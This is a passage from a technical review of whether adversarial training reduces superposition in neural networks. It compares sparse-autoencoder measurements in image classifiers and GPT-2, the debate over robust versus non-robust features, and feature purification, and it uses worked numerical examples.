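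These results count against the prediction that adversarial training always reduces the number of features. Their implications for superposition are less clear, because the results are changes relative to the standard network, not values of F/N. For example, a layer with 512 neurons might go from 50 effective features to 100, which would double F but only raise F/N from about 0.1 to 0.2. By the paper's definition, this layer would have no superposition before or after adversarial training.

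### Effective features in a ResNet-18

The networks most like those of Gorton and Lewis were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. In these, adversarial training removed up to 50% of the effective features in the first convolution and first stage and changed the middle of the network little. The third and fourth stages ended up with up to four times as many effective features as in the standard network. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the network has to drop features in early layers because small perturbations can easily exploit the simple image statistics there, while later layers can safely add features because they represent more meaningful properties.

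They also varied the width of the whole network from a quarter of normal to double. At a quarter of the width, the growth in the late stages disappeared, and the early layers lost fewer features than before. The normalised slope for the whole network rose by 31.0 per unit of the natural logarithm of width, approaching 80 at double width. The trend was nearly linear, but it is based on only four widths.

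The slope for the whole network mostly describes its last stage. Each stage of a ResNet-18 has twice as many channels as the one before, so it has about four times as many parameters. Because the average gives more weight to layers with more parameters, the last stage gets about three quarters of the weight and the first stage only about 1%. If the early layers lost half of their effective features, the result would barely change.

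The strength of the attacks on CIFAR-10 is unclear. The appendix lists ten PGD steps of size 2/255 but gives neither a norm nor a value of ε. The main text lists values of ε from 0 to 0.3, but these probably don't apply to CIFAR-10. Ten steps of 2/255 cover a distance of at most 0.08, so apart from any random starting point, the attack could not reach even a limit of 0.1. A slope of 80 would also mean that effective features rose by 24 times their original number at ε = 0.3, but the largest growth the paper reports for any layer is fourfold.

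The results make more sense if the largest ε was a few hundredths. Mądry and colleagues used an L∞ limit of 8/255, or about 0.03, on the same dataset. With that limit, a slope of 80 would mean growth to about 3.5 times the original number, which is close to the reported figure. We also couldn't directly compare the ResNet's slopes with those of the small networks, because the two sets would cover very different ranges of ε.

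### The abundance and scarcity regimes

Bereska and colleagues explain their results by the balance between what a task demands and how much a network can represent. In the abundance regime, the task is simple or the network is large, so the network has room to add features that help it resist attacks. In the scarcity regime, the task is hard or the network is small, so the network can become robust only by dropping features, as Elhage and colleagues had predicted.

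This account fits the two main trends, but it leaves several other results unexplained:

- With three classes, the number of effective features often rose at ε = 0.1 and then fell below its original level at ε = 0.3.
- Fully connected networks sometimes had fewer effective features with two classes than with three.
- The biggest losses were in the first layer of fully connected networks but in the second layer of convolutional ones.
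- The difference between clean and attacked images was sometimes negligible and sometimes large, with no clear pattern.
- The trends were statistically stronger in convolutional networks (p < 0.02) than in fully connected ones (p ≈ 0.09).

The abundance regime makes it harder to attribute the interpretability of robust models to a general reduction in features. Bereska and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. Robust models might replace uninterpretable shortcuts with a larger number of features that people can recognise, or perhaps only robust models in the scarcity regime are easier to interpret. They did not measure interpretability, so their results don't show which explanation is right. To test this directly, researchers could take a wide and a narrow network, check that adversarial training raises F in one and lowers it in the other, and then ask people to interpret the gradients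 and neurons of both.

The two SAE studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Gorton and Lewis | Bereska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | ImageNet | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| Networks | ResNet-18 | Small fully connected and convolutional networks, and ResNet-18 |
| Attacks in training | L2, ε up to 5 | PGD, norm not stated |
| Dictionary size | 8 times the layer's width | 4 times the layer's width |
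| Measure | Reconstruction error at fixed L0 | Effective features |
| Effect of adversarial training | Lower error | Fewer or more effective features, depending on task, width and layer |

Their results may be compatible. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a ResNet-18 trained on it is probably in the scarcity regime, where Bereska and colleagues would also expect fewer features.

### Other work with learned dictionaries

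Before anyone applied SAEs to this question, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, tried to reconstruct images from as few features as possible, using random features or features learned by standard or robust networks. The robust networks' features gave the sparsest reconstructions. The experiment reconstructed pixels, not hidden activations, so it doesn't measure how many features a layer holds.

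Allen-Zhu and Li also expected adversarial perturbations for a standard network to be dense mixtures of many robust features, and those for a robust network to be purer. The perturbations for the standard networks were almost entirely linear combinations of the robust features. A perturbation that mixes many features would fit the idea that attacks exploit interference.

The most carefully matched SAE comparison uses GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) further trained two copies of the model on the same billion tokens of text, one with attacks on the vectors that represent the words and one without. He then trained three SAEs on each copy, all with 12,288 entries and an average L0 of 32.

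The SAEs' reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the robust model, and the results for the two models did not overlap. The difference was about 12% when Elimadi normalised the activations, so its size depends heavily on how they are scaled. The robust model also used fewer dictionary entries on a task that involved identifying which of two people a sentence refers to. At the relevant words, 1,196 entries were active, compared with 1,612 for the standard model. Both results agree with those of Gorton and Lewis, but they come from a different kind of network and attack. Elimadi concludes from the reconstruction error only that this type of SAE can compress the robust model's activations more easily.

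The networks needed for a similar test on large image models already exist. *Robust CLIP* (2024) describes two ways to make CLIP's image encoder robust by further training, TeCoA, which uses labelled images, and FARE, which uses no labels. FARE is less accurate than TeCoA on ImageNet, but it is about as robust and keeps accuracy on other classification tasks close to that of the original CLIP. If SAEs showed the same change in both encoders, adversarial training would be a more likely cause than the labels. No one appears to have published an SAE comparison of these encoders, or of any other adversarially trained vision transformer.

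## How well do sparse-autoencoder measurements track superposition?

An SAE's reconstruction error and number of effective features depend on superposition, but they also depend on other properties of a layer's activations. Adversarial training may change some of those properties too.

### Correlated neurons can lower reconstruction error

Either reduced superposition or stronger correlation between neurons would lower the SAE error of robust classifiers. Gorton and Lewis could think only of reduced superposition.

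A layer of four neurons, each with a variance of 1 and each representing one feature, has a total variance of 4 and no superposition. If the neurons vary independently, every direction carries a variance of 1, so reconstructing the layer's activations from a single fixed direction leaves at least 3 of the 4 units of variance, or 75%, unexplained.

Now suppose the four features tend to occur together, so that every pair of neurons has a correlation of 0.9. The direction (½, ½, ½, ½) then carries a variance of

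¼ × (4 × 1 + 12 × 0.9) = 3.7

and leaves only 0.3 of the 4 units unexplained, or 7.5%. The error is ten times smaller, yet the layer still has four features on four neurons. Standardising the activations, as Gorton and Lewis did, makes no difference here because every neuron already has a variance of 1.

A real SAE can use different dictionary entries for different inputs, which narrows the gap between the independent and correlated layers but doesn't close it. Suppose the SAE has 32 entries for four neurons and can use only one entry per input. If the independent neurons follow a normal distribution, their activations point in every direction equally often. Each entry then has to reconstruct all the activations in a cone around it, and even 32 ideally placed entries leave at least 16% of the variance unexplained. In the correlated layer, two entries pointing opposite ways along the shared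 direction reduce the unexplained variance to 7.5%, and the other 30 can only reduce it further.

This kind of change occurs in robust image classifiers. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (Kong, Margalit and colleagues, 2022) compared standard and robust versions of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on about 3,000 ImageNet photographs. It used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a layer's activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. The variance along the i-th direction was roughly proportional to i^(−α). Across layers, α was higher in the robust networks, so their variance was concentrated in fewer directions.

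Kong and colleagues call the difference slight, but even a slight difference can matter. In a layer with 512 channels whose variances follow this rule exactly, the best 16 fixed directions leave about 85% of the variance unexplained when α is 0.5 and 80% when α is 0.6. Gorton and Lewis don't report α for their classifiers, so it's unclear how much of their result could be due to correlation.

The two explanations may also overlap. Kong and colleagues showed the networks patches with stripes of different widths and found that fewer neurons in the robust networks preferred very fine stripes. If robust networks drop features that encode fine detail, this could both reduce superposition and concentrate the remaining activity. It isn't possible to tell from the spectrum alone whether a network has dropped these features or kept all its features but uses them in a more correlated way.

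Correlation can also make a layer with a lot of superposition look simple. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders like those of Elhage and colleagues on lists of the common words that appear in a passage. Because "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, an overlap between their directions helps the model reconstruct both. In a simpler test with 12 features whose correlations formed a cycle, like the months of the year, models with very few dimensions arranged all 12 in a circle. A circle lies in a plane, so two directions can describe activity that involves 12 features. An SAE could reconstruct such activity with little error even though the features far outnumber the dimensions.

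Gorton and Lewis compared classifiers at the same L0, but the same L0 may not suit them all. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tested SAEs on synthetic orthogonal features, some of which were correlated. When L0 was too low, the SAEs merged correlated features into single dictionary entries, even though the features were not in superposition. In Gorton and Lewis's SAEs without a fixed L0, between 33 and 126 entries were active on clean images, depending on the layer. Their TopK SAEs allowed only 8, 16 or 32. If these limits were too low, part of the difference in error between classifiers could reflect how easily each one's features merge.

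### What the number of effective features leaves out

Bereska and colleagues found the 0.94 correlation in 100 toy models that compressed 20 features into five neurons, with sparsity ranging from 0.1% to 99.9%. Such a wide range of sparsity produces large differences in superposition, so the result is good evidence that the measure can rank networks that differ greatly, but weaker evidence that it can detect the smaller differences adversarial training might cause. Bereska and colleagues could test this by adversarially training the toy models and checking whether the SAE estimate changes by the same amount as the reference value.

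A test on small transformers gives the measure more support. Bereska and colleagues compressed networks that reverse a short sequence and measured about 12 effective features. Performance declined and then collapsed once the networks had fewer dimensions than these features needed. The measure therefore came close to a literal count of features on this simple task, where features are active on most inputs.

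Features in image classifiers are probably much rarer, and the measure gives rare features very little weight. Suppose a layer with 20 neurons has ten common features that share 99% of the activation equally, and 100 rare features that share the other 1% equally. The entropy is about 2.38, so there are e^2.38 ≈ 10.8 effective features. The superposition measure is 10.8/20, or 0.54, which suggests that the layer has fewer features than neurons, but it represents 110 features in 20 dimensions. Rare features are also the ones that a network can put in superposition with the least interference.

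The measure depends on how evenly the activation is spread, so adversarial training could also raise it without adding features, by making a network rely less on one dominant pattern.

Another problem is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one entry with several more specific ones. An entry for dogs might become separate entries for dogs' heads and bodies. If every entry splits into two that are equally active, the number of effective features doubles even though the network has not changed.

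Bereska and colleagues tested for splitting with networks of 64 neurons trained on simple logic tasks. They varied the dictionary size from half the number of neurons to 16 times as many. As the dictionary grew, the number of effective features levelled off when the activity penalty λ was at least 0.1, but kept growing when λ was 0.01. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether. They used λ = 0.1 for every network in their adversarial training experiments.

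The same SAE settings may affect two networks differently. An SAE's squared error grows with the square of the activations, but its activity penalty grows only in proportion to them. If one network's activations are ten times as large as another's, a penalty weight of 0.1 on the first is equivalent to 0.01 on the second, and the first network's features could split more. Bereska and colleagues don't list any standardisation among their SAE settings. If adversarial training enlarged the activations in the last stages of their ResNet-18, splitting could explain some of the growth in effective features there.

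### Weight norms in toy models

In toy models, researchers can calculate features per dimension from the squared weights, without an SAE. But this measure also falls when the weights shrink. If a model represents 40 features in 20 dimensions with directions of length 1, the measure is 40/20 = 2. If every direction shrinks to length 0.9, the measure falls to 40 × 0.81/20 = 1.62, although the model still has the same 40 features at the same angles.

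Adversarial training may shrink the toy model's weights, because smaller weights reduce the effect of perturbations. The model applies W and then its transpose, so shrinking W to 0.9 of its size cuts the effect of any perturbation to 81% before the bias and ReLU, but it also makes the reconstruction of clean inputs less accurate. Shrinkage also reduces the dot products between features. Scaling every feature vector by about 0.71 would halve them. The lower features-per-dimension values and smaller overlaps that Gorton and Lewis found in robust toy models could therefore come partly from smaller weights.

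In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi also counted the features that each model had in effect dropped, meaning those with directions shorter than 0.01. Robust toy models dropped more features than standard ones at all four sparsity levels tested, so shrinkage alone doesn't explain the reduction. However, Elimadi chose levels between 78% and 90% because the effect was consistent in that range.

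Correlated features cause a different problem for the measure. Prieto and colleagues showed that when d correlated features vary in only m directions, a model can reconstruct them all with a total squared weight of m instead of d. Twelve features that vary in only four directions, represented in four dimensions, would therefore give a measure of 1, which indicates no superposition, even though there are three features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis's toy features were independent, so this problem doesn't affect their results, but it could arise with correlated features like those in photographs.

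### Whether SAEs agree on the features

All SAE measurements also depend on the SAE's random starting weights. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most features reappeared in nearly every SAE or in almost none.

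The unstable features were active less often and mattered little individually. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to allow for their lower activity, but removing the unstable ones still harmed the reconstruction much less. The unstable features also occupied similar regions of activation space in different SAEs. The SAEs seem to divide the same region in different ways, so they can reconstruct a layer equally well with different features.

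The number of active entries, k, has a large effect on stability. According to *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), in SAEs trained on a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable across seeds with k = 64, 56% with k = 128 and almost none with k = 256. A comparison of individual features in standard and robust networks could therefore find differences that come only from the SAEs.

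Even stable features may have several meanings. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured each feature's dominance, its share of the total activation on an input, in hundreds of SAEs for language models. The most dominant features tended to be harder to interpret and were more often near-duplicates of other features. Averages that weight all features equally can hide this, because a few features account for much of the activity. The ten most frequently active features supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation, and over 30% in some SAEs with thousands of features.

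The count of effective features gives the most weight to the dictionary entries with the largest share of activation. The count is too low when one entry combines two features and too high when two entries are nearly identical. Zhang and Wang also found that sparser SAEs generally had more dominant features, so a stricter limit on activity could lower this count even if the network hasn't changed.

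### A controlled comparison in GPT-2

Elimadi's GPT-2 comparison controlled for more of these problems than either image study. Besides its 2.65% lower SAE error, the robust model had 26% fewer active SAE features on a task that required identifying which of two people a sentence refers to. Both models answered more than 99% of these questions correctly, so lost ability doesn't explain the robust model's lower feature count.

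On another task, choosing a year later than a given one, the robust model had 36% fewer active features, but its score also fell from 0.67 to 0.44. Some of the missing features may have been ones it needed. The same concern applies to image classifiers, which usually become less accurate on clean images after adversarial training.

Elimadi then tested whether the robust model's computation was simpler, by looking for circuits. A circuit is a part of the network that can perform a task when the rest of the network receives misleading information. Elimadi ranked the 32,491 connections between GPT-2's components by their estimated importance, kept the top k, and gave the others the values they would have if the names in the sentence were swapped. If Y is the model's preference for the correct name, the circuit's faithfulness is

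(Y for the circuit − Y with all connections swapped) / (Y for the full model − Y with all connections swapped)

The full model scores 100%. Elimadi tried a fixed series of circuit sizes and recorded the smallest one that reached each level of faithfulness:

| Faithfulness | Connections in the standard model | Connections in the robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
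| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model's circuit was smaller only when Elimadi required high faithfulness (90% or 95%). The same advantage appeared in three other robust models that passed Elimadi's checks and in a pair of models trained on different text. A lower SAE error was therefore a poor predictor of circuit size at lower faithfulness levels.

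The eightfold difference at 95% is also less reliable than it looks. The robust model's faithfulness reached 97% with 2,000 connections, but fell to 92% with 4,000 and rose to 98% with 8,000. If we require the circuit to stay above 95% as it grows, the robust model needs 8,000 connections and the standard model 16,000, only a twofold difference. Elimadi used one set of 200 prompts and didn't estimate how much the results would vary with other prompts.

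To check that the SAE results didn't depend on using SAEs, Elimadi measured α-ReQ, the exponent α that Kong and colleagues also measured in image models. It is calculated by finding the variance of a layer's activations along each principal direction and fitting a line to these variances on logarithmic scales. Elimadi left out the five largest variances and the smallest 10%. Averaged over the layers, α was 0.923 in the standard model and 0.987 in the most robust one. At these values, a direction a hundred times further down the ranking by variance has about 1.4% as much variance in the standard model and 1.1% in the robust one.

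The result confirms that the robust model's activations are easier to compress, but it doesn't establish that the model has less superposition. In the four-neuron example, correlation alone makes the variances fall off steeply, changing them from 1, 1, 1, 1 to 3.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1. A covariance matrix also can't be used to identify more features than there are neurons, as Bereska and colleagues point out about a related method. The spectral measure can therefore test for the main rival explanation of a lower SAE error, but it can't detect superposition.

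Elimadi's other robust models suggest that the spectrum isn't the whole explanation either. Two of them were almost equally robust and had similar values of α in the layer where Elimadi trained the SAEs, but their SAE errors were 1.124 and 1.143. That difference is about 70% of the difference between the standard model (1.153) and the most robust model (1.126), by the same calculation. SAE error must depend on something else about adversarial training, such as the mix of clean and attacked text, which differed between these two models.

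### Why the two image studies might disagree

Gorton and Lewis found lower SAE error in robust ImageNet classifiers, while Bereska and colleagues found more effective features in the last two stages of a robust CIFAR-10 classifier. The studies used different measures, and both results could occur in the same layer without any change in its number of features.

Suppose a standard layer has ten features, one of which accounts for 55% of their total activation and the others for 5% each. The SAE cannot reconstruct 20% of the layer's variance, which consists of weak, irregular activity. Adversarial training reduces this irregular activity to 5% and makes the network use the ten features equally. The SAE's error falls from 20% to 5%, as Gorton and Lewis would predict, while the number of effective features rises from 5.3 to 10, as Bereska and colleagues found in the late stages. Neither measure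 can show whether the irregular activity consisted of many weak features, in which case losing it would reduce superposition.

The two studies also trained their SAEs differently, which could affect the results as much as the choice of measure. Gorton and Lewis fixed L0 and standardised the activations, while Bereska and colleagues fixed the activity penalty and let L0 vary. With a fixed penalty, a change in the scale of the activations can change both L0 and the amount of feature splitting.

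The networks themselves may also differ, since ImageNet's 1,000 classes may put its classifiers in the scarcity regime. The studies are hard to compare on width because Gorton and Lewis describe their networks inconsistently. The choice of layer probably explains less, since both studies covered all four stages of a ResNet.

The difference in training attacks is the hardest to assess. An L2 limit of 5 on an ImageNet picture allows a change of about 0.013 to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, if the attack spreads the change evenly. An L∞ limit of 8/255, which is common for CIFAR-10, allows a change of 0.031 to every value. Bereska and colleagues don't state their norm or limit for CIFAR-10, so their networks may have trained against stronger or weaker attacks.

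The most informative next experiment would measure both SAE error and the number of effective features in the same layers of the ImageNet classifiers that Gorton and Lewis used. It would use standardised activations, a range of L0 values and several SAE training seeds. If error fell while effective features rose, the choice of measure would explain at least part of the disagreement. If both fell, the next step would be to train networks on ImageNet subsets with ten, 100 and 1,000 classes, using one attack and several widths, to test whether the task or the width reverses the effect.

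The same experiment needs a control for correlation, which neither study included. For each layer, the researchers could generate artificial activations from a normal distribution with the same means and covariances as the real ones. These would preserve the correlations between neurons but not any sparse features. If SAE error fell as much from the standard to the robust model with artificial activations as with real ones, correlation would be enough to explain Gorton and Lewis's result. A larger drop with the real activations would be evidence that adversarial training also changes the features or how they overlap.

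## Do robust models keep fewer features, or different ones?

Robust models could be easier to interpret because they rely on different features, even if they represent just as many as standard models. If a standard model recognises dogs partly from faint patterns that people can't see, those patterns will appear throughout its gradients and visualizations. A model that relies on ears and tails instead will produce clearer images. This explanation is hard to distinguish from reduced superposition, because a model that stops using some features may or may not replace them with others.

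### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, developed the best-known version of this account. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

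E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

A useful feature is robust if the correlation stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation δ for each image:

E[ min over δ in S of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A feature that is useful on clean images but fails this test is non-robust. The weak pixels in the earlier linear classifier were non-robust features. Standard training uses such features anyway because it rewards anything that helps predict the label.

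Superposition researchers use "feature" differently, to mean a property that a network represents. Suppose a crowded layer has a readout for fur that also picks up interference from other features. The readout is useful because fur helps identify dogs, but an attacker can change it through the interference. Under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, the readout is a single non-robust feature, even though fur itself is hard to fake. They acknowledge that their definition allows a feature to combine a robust signal with useless, fragile ones, but argue that their experiments rule this out as the explanation for their results.

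### Training on modified images

In one experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they took another image at random and changed its pixels until a robust ResNet-50's last hidden layer responded to it almost as it did to the original. The new image received the original's label. Any pattern that the robust network ignored came from the random starting image, so it had no systematic relation to the label. As a control, they made a second dataset in the same way with a standard network. They then used standard training on both datasets and tested the resulting networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, with and without L2 attacks:

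| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.25 | Accuracy at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, on original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, on images matched to a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, on images matched to a standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing which patterns predict the label made the network in the third row fairly robust without training on any adversarial examples. But we can't infer from this result whether the number of features stayed the same, since a network may represent fewer features when fewer patterns are useful. Comparing SAE measurements for the networks in the last two rows would help, because both had standard training.

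In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are enough to learn from. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 image, with an L2 limit of 0.5, so that a standard network would assign it to the next class in the list, and then labelled it as that class. To a person, the resulting images look mislabelled, such as cats labelled "deer". A new network trained on them classified 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. If it had learned from what people see, it would have called cats deer in the test as well and scored close to zero. On the nine-class version of ImageNet, a network trained the same way classified 64.4% correctly.

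The scores were higher when the new labels were random, at 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on ImageNet. However, random labels also let a network learn a little from robust features. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature starts out unrelated to the label, so shifting it towards each assigned label creates a small correlation that a network can learn. When every cat is labelled "deer", the robust features are strongly correlated with the wrong label, and a small shift can't reverse that.

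These results are a problem for the idea that attacks work only through interference. If an attack made a cat look like a deer by pushing unrelated features that happen to overlap with "deer" in one network, a new network would learn to associate those unrelated features with deer, which wouldn't help it recognise real deer. Interference can explain the results only if the new network's features overlap much as the old one's do, so that the perturbation activates "deer" in both. Features might overlap this way in networks trained on similar data, but the experiment didn't test this.

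Non-robust features may also be less general than the word "feature" suggests. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that non-robust features obtained by attacking supervised classifiers became largely useless for networks trained by self-supervised methods, which learn without labels, while robust features remained as useful as natural ones.

Relying on different features can also align gradients. Ilyas and colleagues analysed two classes of images that follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The best classifier's gradient points along Σ⁻¹μ, which gives more weight to directions in which images vary little. L2 adversarial training keeps the same μ but makes the learned variances larger and more equal. For example, if two pixels have μ = (1, 0.2) and variances of 1 and 0.01, the standard gradient points along (1, 20), 76 degrees away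 from μ. Adversarial training at one strength (λ = 4 in their formula) changes the learned variances to 1.46 and 0.31, which reduces the angle to 32 degrees. This classifier is linear, so superposition plays no part in the improvement.

### Adversarial examples that are not features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial perturbations contain nothing a new network can usefully learn. Standard PGD follows the gradient towards the target class, which may add real signs of that class, such as a bluer background for "plane". Nakkiran's attack searched for a perturbation that made one network choose the wrong class while ten others trained on the same data still chose the right one.

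Nakkiran then repeated the mislabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 with both kinds of attack. In the table, "true labels" means that the retrained network classifies a cat as a cat, and "shifted labels" means that it classifies a cat as a deer.

| Attack | Fools the target network | Fools a newly trained network | Retrained network's accuracy on true labels | Retrained network's accuracy on shifted labels |
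|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the target network almost every time but rarely fooled a new one. Networks trained on the perturbed images learned only to associate the visible content with the wrong labels.

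A network can be vulnerable even when its training data seem to have no fragile patterns. Nakkiran generated images that were all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. With pixel values of −1 and 1, a linear classifier can resist any L∞ attack up to 0.9. But a ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its prediction on almost every test image under an attack of 0.01. After one epoch, before it had fitted the wrong labels, the same network was robust.

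Nakkiran also objected to the definition of a non-robust feature. For every robust feature, there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data, so every dataset has non-robust features by definition. For example, the earlier two-pixel models 3x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ have equal scores on every natural image, but the first is easier to attack.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, which means that fixing a network's other errors won't remove its vulnerability. They also thought Nakkiran's result strengthened the link between useful features and attacks that transfer between networks, since his attacks didn't transfer and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. In their own experiments, architectures that learned more from the perturbed images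 were also easier to fool with attacks made for the original network.

The reply also pointed out that networks trained on the mislabelled images learned the non-robust patterns better than the visible content. Nakkiran's replication found the same for L2 attacks (33.2% against 27.3%) but the opposite for L∞ attacks (23.7% against 40.4%), so which of the two the networks learn better depends on the attack.

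Interference is a plausible cause of the attacks that work on only one network, because features could overlap differently in each network. But overfitting could also cause these attacks, as it did with the black and white images. To distinguish these causes, researchers could compare how many SAE entries PGD and Nakkiran's attack activate in the same network.

### From texture to shape, and from fine to coarse detail

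Robust networks rely on different information. Chen and colleagues also tested whole networks on their pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the standard networks followed the shape about 25% of the time and the robust ones 67%. For ResNet-50, the share was 22% in the standard version and 70% in the robust one.

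Chen and colleagues then removed one kind of information at a time from photographs that both versions of a network had classified correctly. When they cut the photographs into squares and scrambled the squares, the standard ResNet-50 recognised 58% and the robust one 34%. On black and white images with almost no texture, the standard network recognised 17% and the robust one 54%. On silhouettes, the figures were 4% and 22%. The robust networks weren't better with unfamiliar images in general. Across 15 common distortions, such as noise and blur, the robust ResNet-50 averaged 49% accuracy and the standard one 57%.

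Describing this change as a shift from texture to shape may be too simple. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argued in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that pictures with conflicting cues force an artificial choice. They suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and found that standard convolutional networks rely mainly on local shapes. Scrambling a photograph leaves many local shapes intact, so Chen and colleagues' results could reflect a shift from local shapes to larger ones.

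Robust networks also use less fine detail. Any image is a sum of waves, where low frequencies capture broad changes in brightness and high frequencies capture fine detail. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained networks on ImageNet pictures with the low frequencies removed. These networks reached over 50% accuracy using detail that people can barely see, so fine detail contains a lot of information that predicts the label.

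On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made a network less sensitive to high frequencies and somewhat more sensitive to the lowest ones. Accuracy rose from 68% to 83% on images with shot noise, which changes many pixels separately, and from 57% to 80% on images with glass blur. But it fell from 90% to 73% on images with fog, which mostly changes low frequencies. Training on random noise caused a similar shift, which may help explain why networks trained on noise can also have recognisable gradients.

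Yin and colleagues suggest that robust gradients look meaningful because they contain more low frequencies, which feature visualization methods such as jitter are designed to encourage. *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers* (2022) supports this. It found that the mix of frequencies in input gradients was much closer to that of the training images in robust models than in standard ones. This also fits the off-manifold account, since natural images contain relatively little high-frequency detail. *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) also found that adversarially trained models depend on low frequencies, and treated this as a weakness to correct.

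Removing fine detail isn't enough to make a standard network robust, however. Yin and colleagues found that their standard network was vulnerable at nearly every frequency, so an attacker limited to low frequencies would still succeed.

None of these tests measures how many features a network represents. A network that stops using fine detail could leave the freed capacity unused, which would reduce superposition, or use it to represent more shapes. Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can add effective features in large networks, which suggests that a network could replace the features it drops.

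### Purified weights

A robust network might also keep the same main features and represent each one more cleanly. Allen-Zhu and Li proposed this in *Feature Purification*. They argued that standard training leaves each neuron's weights with one main feature plus small amounts of a great many others:

w = αM₁ + β₂M₂ + β₃M₃ + …

Here M₁ is the direction of the neuron's main feature, and the β terms form what they call a dense mixture. In their theory, each image contains only a few features, and every feature is weakly related to the label. Each training step therefore adds a little of each feature to the neuron. Adversarial training removes the mixture but keeps the main feature.

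Allen-Zhu and Li proved that this happens in a network with one hidden layer. After standard training, small perturbations could fool the network. After adversarial training, even with a simple one-step attack, the network resisted every perturbation of the same size. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, neurons' weights stayed similar when a network that had received standard training was then trained adversarially, as we would expect if the main features survived.

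A small mixture can do a lot of damage. Suppose there are 10,000 features at right angles to one another, and a layer has one neuron for each. One neuron's weights are 1 on its main feature and 0.02, positive or negative, on each of the other 9,999. If a photograph contains 20 of those other features at strength 1, with random signs on their weights, they typically change the neuron's input by only about 0.02 × √20 ≈ 0.09. But an attacker can change all the features at once. With an L2 limit of 0.5, the best attack changes the neuron's input by

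0.5 × √(1 + 9,999 × 0.0004) ≈ 1.1

which is more than the main feature contributes when it is present. Without the mixture, the same attack could change the input by only 0.5.

The mixture multiplies the effect of the attack by about 2.2, the same factor as in the earlier example of 100 features in 20 dimensions. Features overlapped in that example because the layer had too few dimensions, but this layer has room for every feature. Purification removes the interference while keeping all 10,000 features, so it makes the network more robust without reducing the number of features per dimension. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, too, the data have as many dimensions as features, and the features are at right angles.

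The mixture also makes up 80% of the squared length of the neuron's weights. A visualization that follows these weights would therefore consist mostly of the mixture, and purification would make it much clearer. The neuron's natural exemplars would hardly change, because a photograph gives an input of about 1 if it has the main feature and close to 0 if it doesn't, whether or not the mixture is there. This matches Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that adversarial training helped people only with visualizations.

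However, purification alone doesn't explain why Chen and colleagues found fewer object detectors and more colour and texture detectors in robust networks. If every neuron kept its main feature, the number of each type of detector should stay about the same.

The mixture also complicates the distinction between robust and non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues would call it a non-robust feature because it is weakly related to the label and easy to reverse, yet every feature in it could be robust on its own. A network can therefore lose a non-robust feature in their sense and still represent all the same properties.

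### A toy model that drops 70 features

Elimadi proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding non-robust features. This proposal combines the idea that robust models keep fewer features with the idea that they keep different ones. To test it, Elimadi trained toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Before training, Elimadi multiplied 30 randomly chosen features by 6 to represent robust features and the other 70 by 0.2 to represent non-robust ones.

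At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At sparsities of 0.88 and 0.90, the standard model dropped none. The design made this result very likely, so it is weaker confirmation than it looks.

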